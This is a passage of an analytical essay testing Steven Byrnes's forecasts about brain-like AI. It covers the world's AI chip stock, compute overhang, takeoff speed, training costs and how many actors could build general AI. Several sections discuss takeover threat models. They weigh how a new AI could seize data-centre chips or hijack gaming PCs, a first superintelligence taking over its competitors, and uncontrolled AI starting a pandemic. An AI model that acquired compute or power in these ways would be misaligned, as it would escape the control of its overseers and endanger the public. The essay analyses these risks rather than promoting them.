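The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold that year. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times as large, the total will pass 50 million by the end of the year. A July 2026 count in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) found that about 60 giant sites have 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27%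 of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of 44 million, which is consistent with this growth but is not a very reliable estimate, because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. Google's TPUv7 can do 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. Amazon's Trainium2 can do about two-thirds as many as an H100.

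Companies rarely publish their sales, so some of the inputs are informed guesses. For example, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large campuses held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It estimates that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips in use, which gives a total of 2.5 million. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which is far less than the uncertainty about the brain.

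The count covers only dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. It leaves out gaming graphics cards, which matter most here because Byrnes thinks one of them could run a human-level mind. Every ten million cards as fast as an RTX 4090 (8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s each) would add 800,000 H100-equivalents. The count also leaves out ordinary processors and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. But it includes chips that have worn out, though most of the stock is too new for that to matter much.

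### From chips to brains

A human-brain equivalent is enough chip capacity to match one brain's estimated FLOP/s. The table converts three sizes of the chip stock.

| Chip stock (H100-equivalents) | Brains (low value, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) | Brains (middle value, 10¹⁵) | Brains (high value, 10¹⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million (count published in January 2026) | 150 million | 15 million | 150,000 |
| 20 million (sold by the end of 2025) | 200 million | 20 million | 200,000 |
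| 50 million (extrapolation to the end of 2026) | 500 million | 50 million | 500,000 |

At the middle value, the chips sold by the end of 2025 are equivalent to about one brain for every 400 people alive. Byrnes suggests, without giving support, that writing the algorithm directly for a chip would cut the computing needed by a factor of 100. That would raise the 200 million brains in the low column to 20 billion, more than twice the world's population.

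The table uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an H100, which is its speed on 16-bit numbers. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so if 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough, every figure in the table doubles.

### What would change the number?

Memory limits could reduce the number far more than that. At one byte per synapse, a brain fills the memory of 1,250 H100s, so 20 million H100s could store only 16,000 separate brains. At Byrnes's estimate of 100 gigabytes per mind, the same chips could store 16 million.

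Copies of one mind could share most of their memory, as Cannell suggests. But a brain-like AI keeps learning, and copies that learned different things would each have to store their differences separately. Nobody knows how much memory that would take.

Limited memory bandwidth could also lower the number. In an example from *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, 20 H100s run a model that takes up 1.6 terabytes. The arithmetic for one step takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the model from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. At that rate, 20 million H100s would match only 40,000 brains at the middle value. Companies avoid most of this waste by answering many users at once. Brain-like AIs could do the same only if many copies ran together and still shared most of their memory.

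Newer chips have improved more at running AI than their arithmetic speed suggests. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li's measure accounts for memory and communication between chips. H100-equivalents leave out both, so they are a better guide to the capacity for training AI than to the capacity for running it.

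Computing equivalent to 20 million brains, the figure in the middle column, could do the work of more than 20 million employees because chips can run around the clock. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks works 1,920 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so one brain's worth of computing running nonstop could do the work of about 4.6 full-time employees. If chips averaged 40% of their top speed, the 20 million brains would do as much work as about 36 million full-time employees.

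The owner of the chips could also run fewer minds at a higher speed. One mind at ten times human speed needs the same arithmetic as ten minds at human speed, but it would finish a long chain of reasoning sooner. Memory limits this too. Two H100s could hold a 100-gigabyte mind and read all of it in about 17 milliseconds. If a human thought takes 0.3 seconds and the AI had to read its entire memory for each one, it could run at most about 18 times as fast as a person on those two chips. At the middle value, the chips' arithmetic would limit it further, to twice human speed.

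### Two kinds of compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that already exists and that a newly found algorithm could use at once. It can arise because companies bought chips for other purposes before anyone found the algorithm. It can also arise from training itself. If a system takes much more computation to train than to run, then on the day training ends, its developer has a cluster that can run a large number of copies:

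copies = training compute ÷ (training time × FLOP/s of one copy).

The next table applies this at the middle value, for chips running at full speed.

| Training run | Copies the same chips could then run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 lifetimes of compute in 100 days | About 120,000 |
| One lifetime of compute in two weeks | About 800 |
| Whatever ten H100s can do in two weeks | 10 |

The middle row doesn't depend on how much computing the brain does, because a higher figure would raise the computing needed for training and for running by the same factor. Chips that can get through 30 years of training in two weeks can run about 800 minds at normal speed.

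If training takes few chips, the developer can run very few copies on them. If Byrnes is right that ten H100s are enough for training, the developer could then run ten copies, or 100 at the low value for the computing each copy needs. Nearly all of the overhang would be in other people's chips. If training takes many chips, as it does for language models, the developer already controls a large cluster and can use it without anyone's permission.

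### Would earlier general AI have meant a smaller overhang?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that reaching general AI sooner would be safer, partly because fewer chips would be available to run it. Developers would be able to run fewer copies at first, and society would have more time to adjust while factories made more chips.

Byrnes replies that this argument is weak because the stock of chips is already so large. If a few million copies would be enough to transform the world, it hardly matters whether there are chips for 20 million or 60 million.

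The strength of that reply depends on the brain's speed. If the stock of computing grew 3.3-fold a year, the world had roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents when Altman made the argument. These matched about 6 million brains at the low value for the brain's speed, so the overhang was already large, but only about 6,000 at the high value. At the high value, general AI that arrived then would have had a workforce the size of a large company's, and the 2025 stock would give it one more than 30 times as big. In that case Altman had a point, and even now each further year of waiting would make a real difference. But Byrnes's claims that training would take little compute fail at the high value, so someone who accepts them has little reason to accept Altman's argument.

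Trying to build general AI sooner can also make the stock of chips grow faster, because much of the demand for chips comes from companies racing to build better AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Altman argues as if the number of chips depended only on the date.

### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself.

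The companies that train the most advanced models often rent their chips from these owners. The table shows how much computing power five of these companies used in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the middle value for a brain's computing power, each figure is also the equivalent number of brains.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
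|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

The five developers' figures add up to about 6.1 million. Chips take months to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running by then. The five developers were probably using a little under half of those. The rest were used to recommend videos and advertisements, run smaller companies' models, generate images and do scientific work, among other things.

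### Could a new algorithm get hold of them?

One objection is that these chips are already in use. Whoever discovered a new algorithm would have to buy, rent or steal 20 million H100s from their current users. Supply is also tight. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

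But busy chips are still available to anyone who can make better use of them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre run by its rival xAI with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. That is at most $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, or about $5.70 an hour, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid well above the usual rate.

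At that price, an hour of one brain's computation costs 57 cents at the low value, $5.70 at the middle value and $570 at the high value. Anyone running an AI that could do an engineer's job for $5.70 an hour would easily outbid most current users of chips. At $570 an hour, the AI would be worth running only for very valuable work, and most chips would stay with their current users until the algorithm improved or hardware got cheaper.

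How quickly the chips would change hands also depends on who made the discovery. Google could run a new algorithm on its own chips without asking anyone, but about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and it would have to break contracts to take that half back. A small group would have to start with the chips it could afford to rent. At the Colossus price, $1 million would rent about 1,000 H100-equivalents for a week. Renting 2 million, a tenth of the 2025 stock, for a year would cost up to $100 billion, even if such a large order didn't raise the price. The group would therefore first have to earn a great deal of money, find very rich backers or sell the algorithm to one of the big owners.

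Stealing computing power on that scale would be hard to hide, because most of the chips have paying customers who would notice if their work slowed down. Gaming PCs are easier to take over unnoticed, and many sit idle for most of the day. But home internet connections are too slow to split one mind across many machines, so each hijacked PC would have to fit a whole mind on its graphics card, and a 100-gigabyte mind would be too big.

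## Would an efficient new algorithm make AI progress jump?

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence in at most two years. *Foom & Doom 1* does not rule out almost no delay at all, since a single training run might produce the first system that impresses anybody and, within the same week, a superintelligent one. Enough chips already exist, so the forecast depends mostly on how much research is left once the new algorithm starts to work.

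### From obscurity to superintelligence

Language models became useful early because they imitate people. Byrnes thinks that imitation quickly gives a model a lot of ability, but that it is unclear how imitation could take a model far beyond existing human knowledge.

Brain-like AI would learn from people differently than language models do. A person who hears something they don't understand says "huh?", whereas a language model in training becomes more likely to repeat it in the same situation. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can even create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes prefers to compare brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which learned board games without human examples. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more.

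On this account, a brain-like learner would do nothing that language models can't already do until it was close to general intelligence. To attract attention, it would have to use language and do valuable intellectual work, and Byrnes can't think of an obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't also prevent that. Until then, the research would look like probabilistic programming does today, a branch of AI with a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts.

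This is part of why Byrnes estimates that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive system from superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same stage takes millions of person-years. The remaining work would be fairly obvious: add more neurons, run them faster, make the AI more curious, and let copies share what they learn. Neuroscientists have also written roughly 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which Byrnes expects to become useful as soon as someone understands the main principle.

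Training that needs little compute would speed up this work. If a full run takes two weeks, a team can do about 50 in a row in two years and test many variants in parallel.

None of this requires the AI to improve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff as the effort that goes into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. People who expect language models to take off quickly usually think the difficulty is high and rising, but that automated AI researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once someone has the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort would be enough for a fast takeoff. An AI that was good at AI research would be good at nearly everything else too, and self-improvement would only shorten the end of an already short period.

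Byrnes also thinks that nobody will release brain-like AI before it is superintelligent, because for most of its development it would be worse than a language model at anything customers pay for. Its developers would not need revenue to buy chips, and their engineers would gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. Some developers might also hold back because they worried about safety or about whether an AI that works like a brain might be conscious. The argument about revenue holds only if training is cheap. A developer that needed as much compute as GPT-6 Astra would need investors, who would want to see something working.

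### Would weaker versions come first?

Paul Christiano has long argued that takeoff will be gradual because, before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal of money. That will attract investment, which will use up the easy improvements before anyone reaches superintelligence. He counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a gradual takeoff would be fast by this definition, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

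The same reasoning applies to Byrnes's list of obvious improvements. Before their AI matched a person, developers could already make it larger, run it faster or copy it to make up for what it lacked.

Christiano also hopes that weaker, well-behaved AIs will use up the opportunities that a dangerous one could exploit, such as unguarded chips and untapped profits. Byrnes replies that five years of mediocre general AI would still leave plenty of opportunities that only a superintelligence could see. That may be right, but those five years would also give people warning, which they don't get in Byrnes's main scenario.

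Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes applies Christiano's argument to brain-like AI. He argues that early versions would use the brain's principles inefficiently and that developers would combine them with language models, so the new method would partly blend into existing trends. He expects someone with a far bigger cluster to have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

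Greenblatt also doesn't think a simple algorithm would necessarily be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from the basic idea to today's systems took many years of research.

The two also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could get useful results from an early version of a brain-like learner by adding 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation learning. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with its learning, much as a person would learn less if she automatically repeated whatever someone else said. The history of Go programs gives Greenblatt some support, because imitation produced a very impressive system first. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 started by learning from human games, and the stronger AlphaGo Zero, which used none, came a year and a half later.

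Byrnes uses Go differently, comparing language models to the older Go programs and brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt answers that this comparison undermines the basement scenario, because it implies that language models will do a large share of human work before a new method overtakes them, and that overtaking them will take a year or two and vast amounts of compute.

### What could slow it down?

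Byrnes challenges people who expect a gradual takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let brain-like AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of one.

Greenblatt suggests that poor compute efficiency could slow progress. If the first expert-level systems need 1,000 human lifetimes of compute, researchers will have to spend time reducing that requirement, and in the meantime progress will depend on how fast they can get more chips.

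Go gives a rough idea of how much extra compute lies between skilled and superhuman play. Greenblatt measures ability in standard deviations among human players, where two above the middle is roughly the top 2%. Each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's compute raised it by perhaps two to four. Going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human, a climb of 5.5, would therefore take about 30 to 300 times the compute. Greenblatt expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 per tenfold increase by the time it matches top experts. At that rate, the same climb would take

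10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times the compute.

Whether that would slow anyone down depends on how much compute the first skilled system needs. If ten H100s could train a skilled general AI, 38,000 times as much would be 380,000 H100s, a little over half of the largest data centre known in mid-2026. A leading company could do that run almost at once, but a small group could not. If the first skilled system instead took 1,000 lifetimes at the middle value, the same increase would bring the total to about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Training runs that grew fivefold a year would take more than six years to reach that, unless better algorithms reduced the compute needed. So Byrnes's forecast of a sudden takeoff relies heavily on training taking little compute, even if only a few person-years of research remain.

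Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that the brain may depend on about 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared. Researchers who had found only some of them might therefore have a general AI that was extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. Someone else objected that people might not find the innovations in the order evolution did. The modern steam engine developed from cruder engines that all worked, but someone copying the modern engine part by part might have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

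Byrnes answers that a system missing any essential part would not impress anyone, so the search for those parts would come before the 0 to 30 person-years begin. This defends the forecast partly through how it defines the starting point. A machine that learned as well as a rat would do little that customers of language models want, but neuroscientists and roboticists would surely notice it. More such intermediate stages would give specialists more warning, even if the public and the market had none.

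Cannell argues from physics that evolution has already brought the brain close to the limit of how much computation a machine of its kind can do with a given amount of energy. The limit comes largely from having to send signals along wires. If he is right, Yudkowsky was wrong to imagine that an AI could make itself vastly more efficient just by rewriting its own code or redesigning its chips.

But a developer can get more computation by using more energy. At 700 watts per H100, a 100-megawatt data centre could do the arithmetic of about 140,000 brains at the middle value (ignoring cooling) without being more energy-efficient than a brain. One commenter pointed out that computers already outdo people at many tasks without that advantage. Cannell's limits are a good reason to doubt runaway self-improvement, but Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on it. They are a stronger objection to the idea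 that a single graphics card would be enough.

### How often do technologies jump?

Byrnes argues that a much better algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, but gives four examples: wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

The suitcase and the bat are poor matches for AI, because few people were looking for a better one and neither was worth billions of dollars. Nuclear energy is a closer match. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and had a working reactor by the end of 1942, so once they understood the principle, they needed only four years to tap a source of energy millions of times denser than coal. They could not have done it much earlier, because the physics was unknown. Byrnes says the same may be true of AI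 now. But the reactor, and even more the bomb, took a huge organised effort, so nuclear energy is not an example of a small group working unnoticed.

Language models are a more relevant case, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses them to compare two views. On one view, researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. On the other, they spend thousands of person-years finding a long series of improvements that together raise efficiency by many orders of magnitude.

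Byrnes and Christiano both favour the first view. In 2018 Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match 2017's AI within three years. That is 60 person-years, close to Byrnes's figure. They disagree about whether a new kind of algorithm, one that is hard to find, remains to be found.

Byrnes thinks the record shows that gains level off quickly, citing the estimated gain of less than tenfold since the transformer. One reader replied that the experiments behind this estimate had tested only six of more than 40 innovations, and that one of the untested ones, a training method called Muon, gave about a twofold gain by itself. The same reader said that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes answered that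 Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so its data could explain the difference.

Brain-like AI might take years to become capable even if Byrnes is right about its efficiency, because language models did. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the main steps as the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The last two are fairly simple ideas, but thousands of well-funded people did not make them work until five and seven years after the transformer. Byrnes's partial answer is that brain-like AI would not depend on huge collections of data or huge training runs, so researchers could try ideas much faster. That makes a shorter delay plausible, but the history of language models gives little support for a figure as low as 30 person-years.

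### What the Riemann proof does to the analogy

In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that a valuable result can remain undiscovered. A $1 million prize and the prospect of lasting fame had not produced a proof. Byrnes added that the proof need not be complicated, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to find.

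On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the whole proof passed four separate machine checks.

This supports Byrnes's main point. Mathematicians had wanted the result for over 160 years, but Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Five weeks before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the problem was beyond current AI and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. So the decades in which neuroscientists and AI researchers have failed to find a better learning algorithm are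 only weak evidence that one is far away.

The proof gives less support to the idea of a simple core. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones, and a shortened version followed within five days, so an elegant proof may still appear. But the first proof was a sprawling combination of known parts. The first brain-like AI could be one too, which would make it harder for a small team to build.

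A weaker result also came first, when OpenAI announced a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" on 6 October. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this version. Christiano would expect a weaker version to arrive first and provide most of the value. But the full proof came only 45 days later, so an intermediate step doesn't guarantee much time to prepare.

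### What if today's AI finds the new algorithm?

The Riemann proof is also relevant to who might make the discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicted that language models would help with the search only the way Google or a good programming tool does. He added that it might not matter if this prediction was wrong, because the dangerous period would begin after the discovery, whoever made it.

Byrnes still held most of this position in early 2026. In the interview with Liron, Byrnes said a language model might invent an important new mathematical concept but could not then spend months building further concepts on top of it. The new knowledge would exist only in the model's prompt, while most of its knowledge is in its parameters. Byrnes also thought models were much better at work that takes people minutes or hours than at work that takes weeks or months.

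This view rests on Byrnes's belief that reinforcement learning has added little to what models get from imitating text. He defends that belief again in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He told Liron about a paper that found the answers a model gives after reinforcement learning are usually among the first thousand the original model would have tried. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of information.

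But choosing well among a thousand options at every step of a long argument can evidently achieve a lot, at least when a computer can check the result. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. If a better learning algorithm is also a new combination of known ideas, the same kind of search might find it.

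The time limit that Byrnes described is also rising. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Liron cited a figure of about 14 hours in early 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR reported up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with the length doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach tasks that take a month of full-time work (160 hours) in about nine months, and tasks that take a year in under two years. These are mostly software tasks with answers that are easy to check, so the results don't show that a model could develop a new field of its own.

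AI companies disagree about how much AI already speeds up their research. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading developers believed AI was beginning to speed up its own development. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

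Most of that work probably goes into improving language models, and Byrnes has a good explanation of why it might not lead to brain-like AI. One component of a brain-like algorithm might do nothing for a language model, just as a spacecraft's heat tile doesn't make an aeroplane fly better. A company that judged every idea by whether it improved language models would then discard that component.

A company could still set aside some chips for unusual ideas. One percent of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could run 1,700 experiments at once on ten H100s each, or about 44,000 two-week experiments a year. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AI needs so little compute, these would be full-size tests, and AI agents could run them around the clock. The low compute requirement would then help the big laboratories search for the algorithm, as well as the small groups Byrnes worries about.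 The agents would still have to come up with ideas worth testing, and a learning algorithm is harder to judge than a proof because no program can verify that it will keep working at a higher level.

The new algorithm may also have more in common with today's AI than Byrnes expects. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI methods to a family tree, in which general AI and language models share an ancestor. It predicts that general AI will use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. If the shared ancestor is recent, the laboratories' engineers, software and chips will mostly suit the new method, and the laboratories will be able to combine it with existing models, as Greenblatt predicts.

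Discovery inside a leading laboratory would probably make the time from the first working system to superintelligence even shorter. The company could scale the algorithm up on its own chips, without having to earn, borrow or steal anything. Its 300 researchers could do 30 person-years of work in about five weeks if they could divide it perfectly, and AI agents could do some of it. But the discovery would be less surprising, because AI capable of making it would already have changed research and probably much of the economy. Byrnes would then be wrong to expect superintelligence to arrive in a world not very different from that of 2025.

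A single company with a secret algorithm and a long lead could also choose to go slowly, using its head start to test one small improvement at a time. Byrnes regards this as the only realistic way to slow the takeoff on purpose, but thinks it would gain months at best. The company might not be willing to wait even that long if it feared its rivals' AI agents were about to find the same algorithm.

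## Who could build general AI if training were cheap?

A reader replying to *Foom & Doom 1* in 2025 estimated that a human lifetime's worth of computation cost roughly $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. The reader took a lifetime to be 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which lies between the low and middle values for the brain.

### The price of a training run

An H100 running at full speed takes 3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 83,000 hours, to do 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A price of $200,000 for that much computation is therefore $2.40 an hour. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals went for $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

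In the table, the lower cost assumes $2.74 an hour and chips that always run at full speed. The higher cost assumes $3.53 an hour and chips that average 40% of full speed, which is more realistic. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Rental cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | About two weeks on ten H100s | $8,000 to $25,000 | A hobbyist or a graduate student |
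| 3 × 10²³ | A lifetime, according to the 2025 reply | $230,000 to $740,000 | A start-up or a university laboratory |
| 10²⁴ | A lifetime at the middle value | $760,000 to $2.5 million | A well-funded start-up or a rich individual |
| 10²⁶ | A lifetime at the high value | $76 million to $245 million | A large company or a government |

These are the costs of one successful run. A small team would also have to pay for failed runs and salaries, which would soon cost more than the chips. Five researchers at $200,000 each cost $1 million a year, as much as fifty runs at $20,000 each.

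Memory could also raise the price. If Cannell is right that training would take about 1,000 GPUs, using that many H100s for two weeks would cost about $920,000, even if the algorithm needed little arithmetic.

The forecast of $30,000 is close to what the long-run trend in hardware would give. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computation a dollar buys on a GPU doubles about every two years. At that rate, a cost of $200,000 would fall to about $35,000 in five years.

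But H100s have not become cheaper to rent since the reader made the forecast. The price index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $2.79 an hour in July 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. The same run would cost about 40% less on newer Nvidia B200s, which rented for $3.68 an hour in April 2026 and do slightly more than twice as much arithmetic as H100s.

Someone who can afford the chips may still be unable to get them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that GPUs for rent without a long contract had sold out, and that customers who had them would not give them up despite higher prices. But ten H100s are still far easier to find than the 12,000 to 29,000 needed to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days.

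### Tens of thousands of actors?

Byrnes expects that once researchers know and have developed the new method, probably tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't explain how he arrived at this number.

If a training run cost $20,000, many millions of people could afford one, so the limit would be how many had the skill to make it work. If a single gaming card were enough, people would not have to rent hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to individuals. Byrnes points out that an algorithm needing even less than one such card would make no further difference to governance, because the hardware would already be out of anyone's control.

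If training cost $2 million, tens of thousands of companies, universities and rich people could plausibly still afford it. At $200 million the number probably falls to hundreds, and few of those would risk the money on an unfamiliar method. So Byrnes's estimate could still be right if the cost of training were 100 times too low, but not if it were 10,000 times too low.

The estimate also applies once the method is no longer secret. When the method is first discovered, only one actor might be able to build general AI.

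### The access effect and the performance effect

The cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling for years. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe the relationship between money and performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the amount a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance, p, and improves as algorithms get better.

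When either function improves, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. This lets the developers with the largest budgets stay ahead while others reach the level those developers had before.

Suppose some dangerous ability appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. The biggest spenders reach it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. If budgets stay fixed and everyone gets each improvement at the same time, the delay between two developers is

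delay = ln(ratio of their budgets) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost),

with the fall expressed as a factor. A start-up that spends $200,000 would reach the ability about three years after a company that spends $200 million if costs fell tenfold a year, and a little over six years after it if they fell threefold.

In practice, the leaders' budgets grow, which widens the gap between them and smaller developers. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the increase coming from the largest spenders. The gap narrows if performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can no longer improve them much.

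Some dangerous abilities might also appear first in small, specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which costs less than $250 at the prices in the table. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

A sudden discovery of brain-like AI would break two assumptions of this model. The first is that costs fall gradually, which is why developers with smaller budgets have to wait longer. If one discovery made training 10,000 times cheaper, a company and a start-up with a thousandth of its budget could become able to afford it at the same moment. The second assumption is that every developer has access to the method. If a small group made the discovery and kept it secret, the biggest spenders would be unable to use it.

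Byrnes thinks a small group could well discover the algorithm, because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. A start-up or university group might then bring the algorithm to human level on the chips it already had. Making the algorithm run well across a giant data centre, and persuading investors to pay for one, could take longer. Greenblatt instead expects someone with a bigger cluster to reach human level first, while the algorithm is still inefficient.

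Once the method was public, developers who spent more on compute would again have more capable AI. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in compute raises ability by 1.2 standard deviations. If so, a company that spent $200 million on training would have an AI almost five standard deviations more capable than one trained for $20,000. The company could also run far more copies of its AI.

### Would the strong protect everyone else?

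Some people take comfort from this. If the best-resourced developers always have better AI than a careless hobbyist or a criminal, they can use it to defend everyone. Pilz and colleagues suggest that an advanced model could find and fix security flaws before weaker models exploited them. Even if performance reached a ceiling, the leaders could run more copies, or faster ones. On this view, the risk depends on how capable the small actors' AI is compared with everyone else's.

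Byrnes replies that some harms require only a certain absolute level of ability. One or a few AIs as good at science as John von Neumann could probably arrange for a new pandemic disease to be made and released. The existence of a much smarter AI in a company's data centre would not by itself prevent that.

The company might also fail to use its AI for defence. It might be unable to coordinate with others, it might find that defence is much harder than attack, or it might not try. Byrnes compares this to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Byrnes thinks this research should be banned, but many intelligent people and powerful institutions have failed to ban it. The example shows that people who have the power to prevent a danger may still not do so. The comparison is imperfect, because some scientists defend the research as a way to prevent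 pandemics, while few people would defend an AI that was trying to start one.

Pilz and colleagues accept much of this. They note that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. Defence can also require permissions that people are reluctant to give. An AI that protected people from manipulation might have to read their private messages, and one that protected a power company might need to make decisions inside its network without waiting for human approval.

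A developer also can't safely use an AI for defence if it can't control that AI. If a leading company recognises this and doesn't deploy its model, falling costs would still let more and more people build something similar, until one of them deployed it. This possibility is the best reason to care about absolute ability, since it requires no malice and the leaders' advantage wouldn't prevent it.

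Which view is right probably depends on the kind of attack. In computer security, a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone, so a lead helps defenders a lot. In biology, a cure has to be tested, manufactured and given to people, which takes time even if a superintelligence designs it. But an attacker would need laboratory equipment and materials as well as scientific ability.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* also predicts that the first superintelligence could crush or take over all its competitors if it chose to. This complicates the argument, because relative ability would then matter enormously, and the tens of thousands of other actors would get their chance only if the first superintelligence, or whoever controlled it, let them.

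### What else a small group would need

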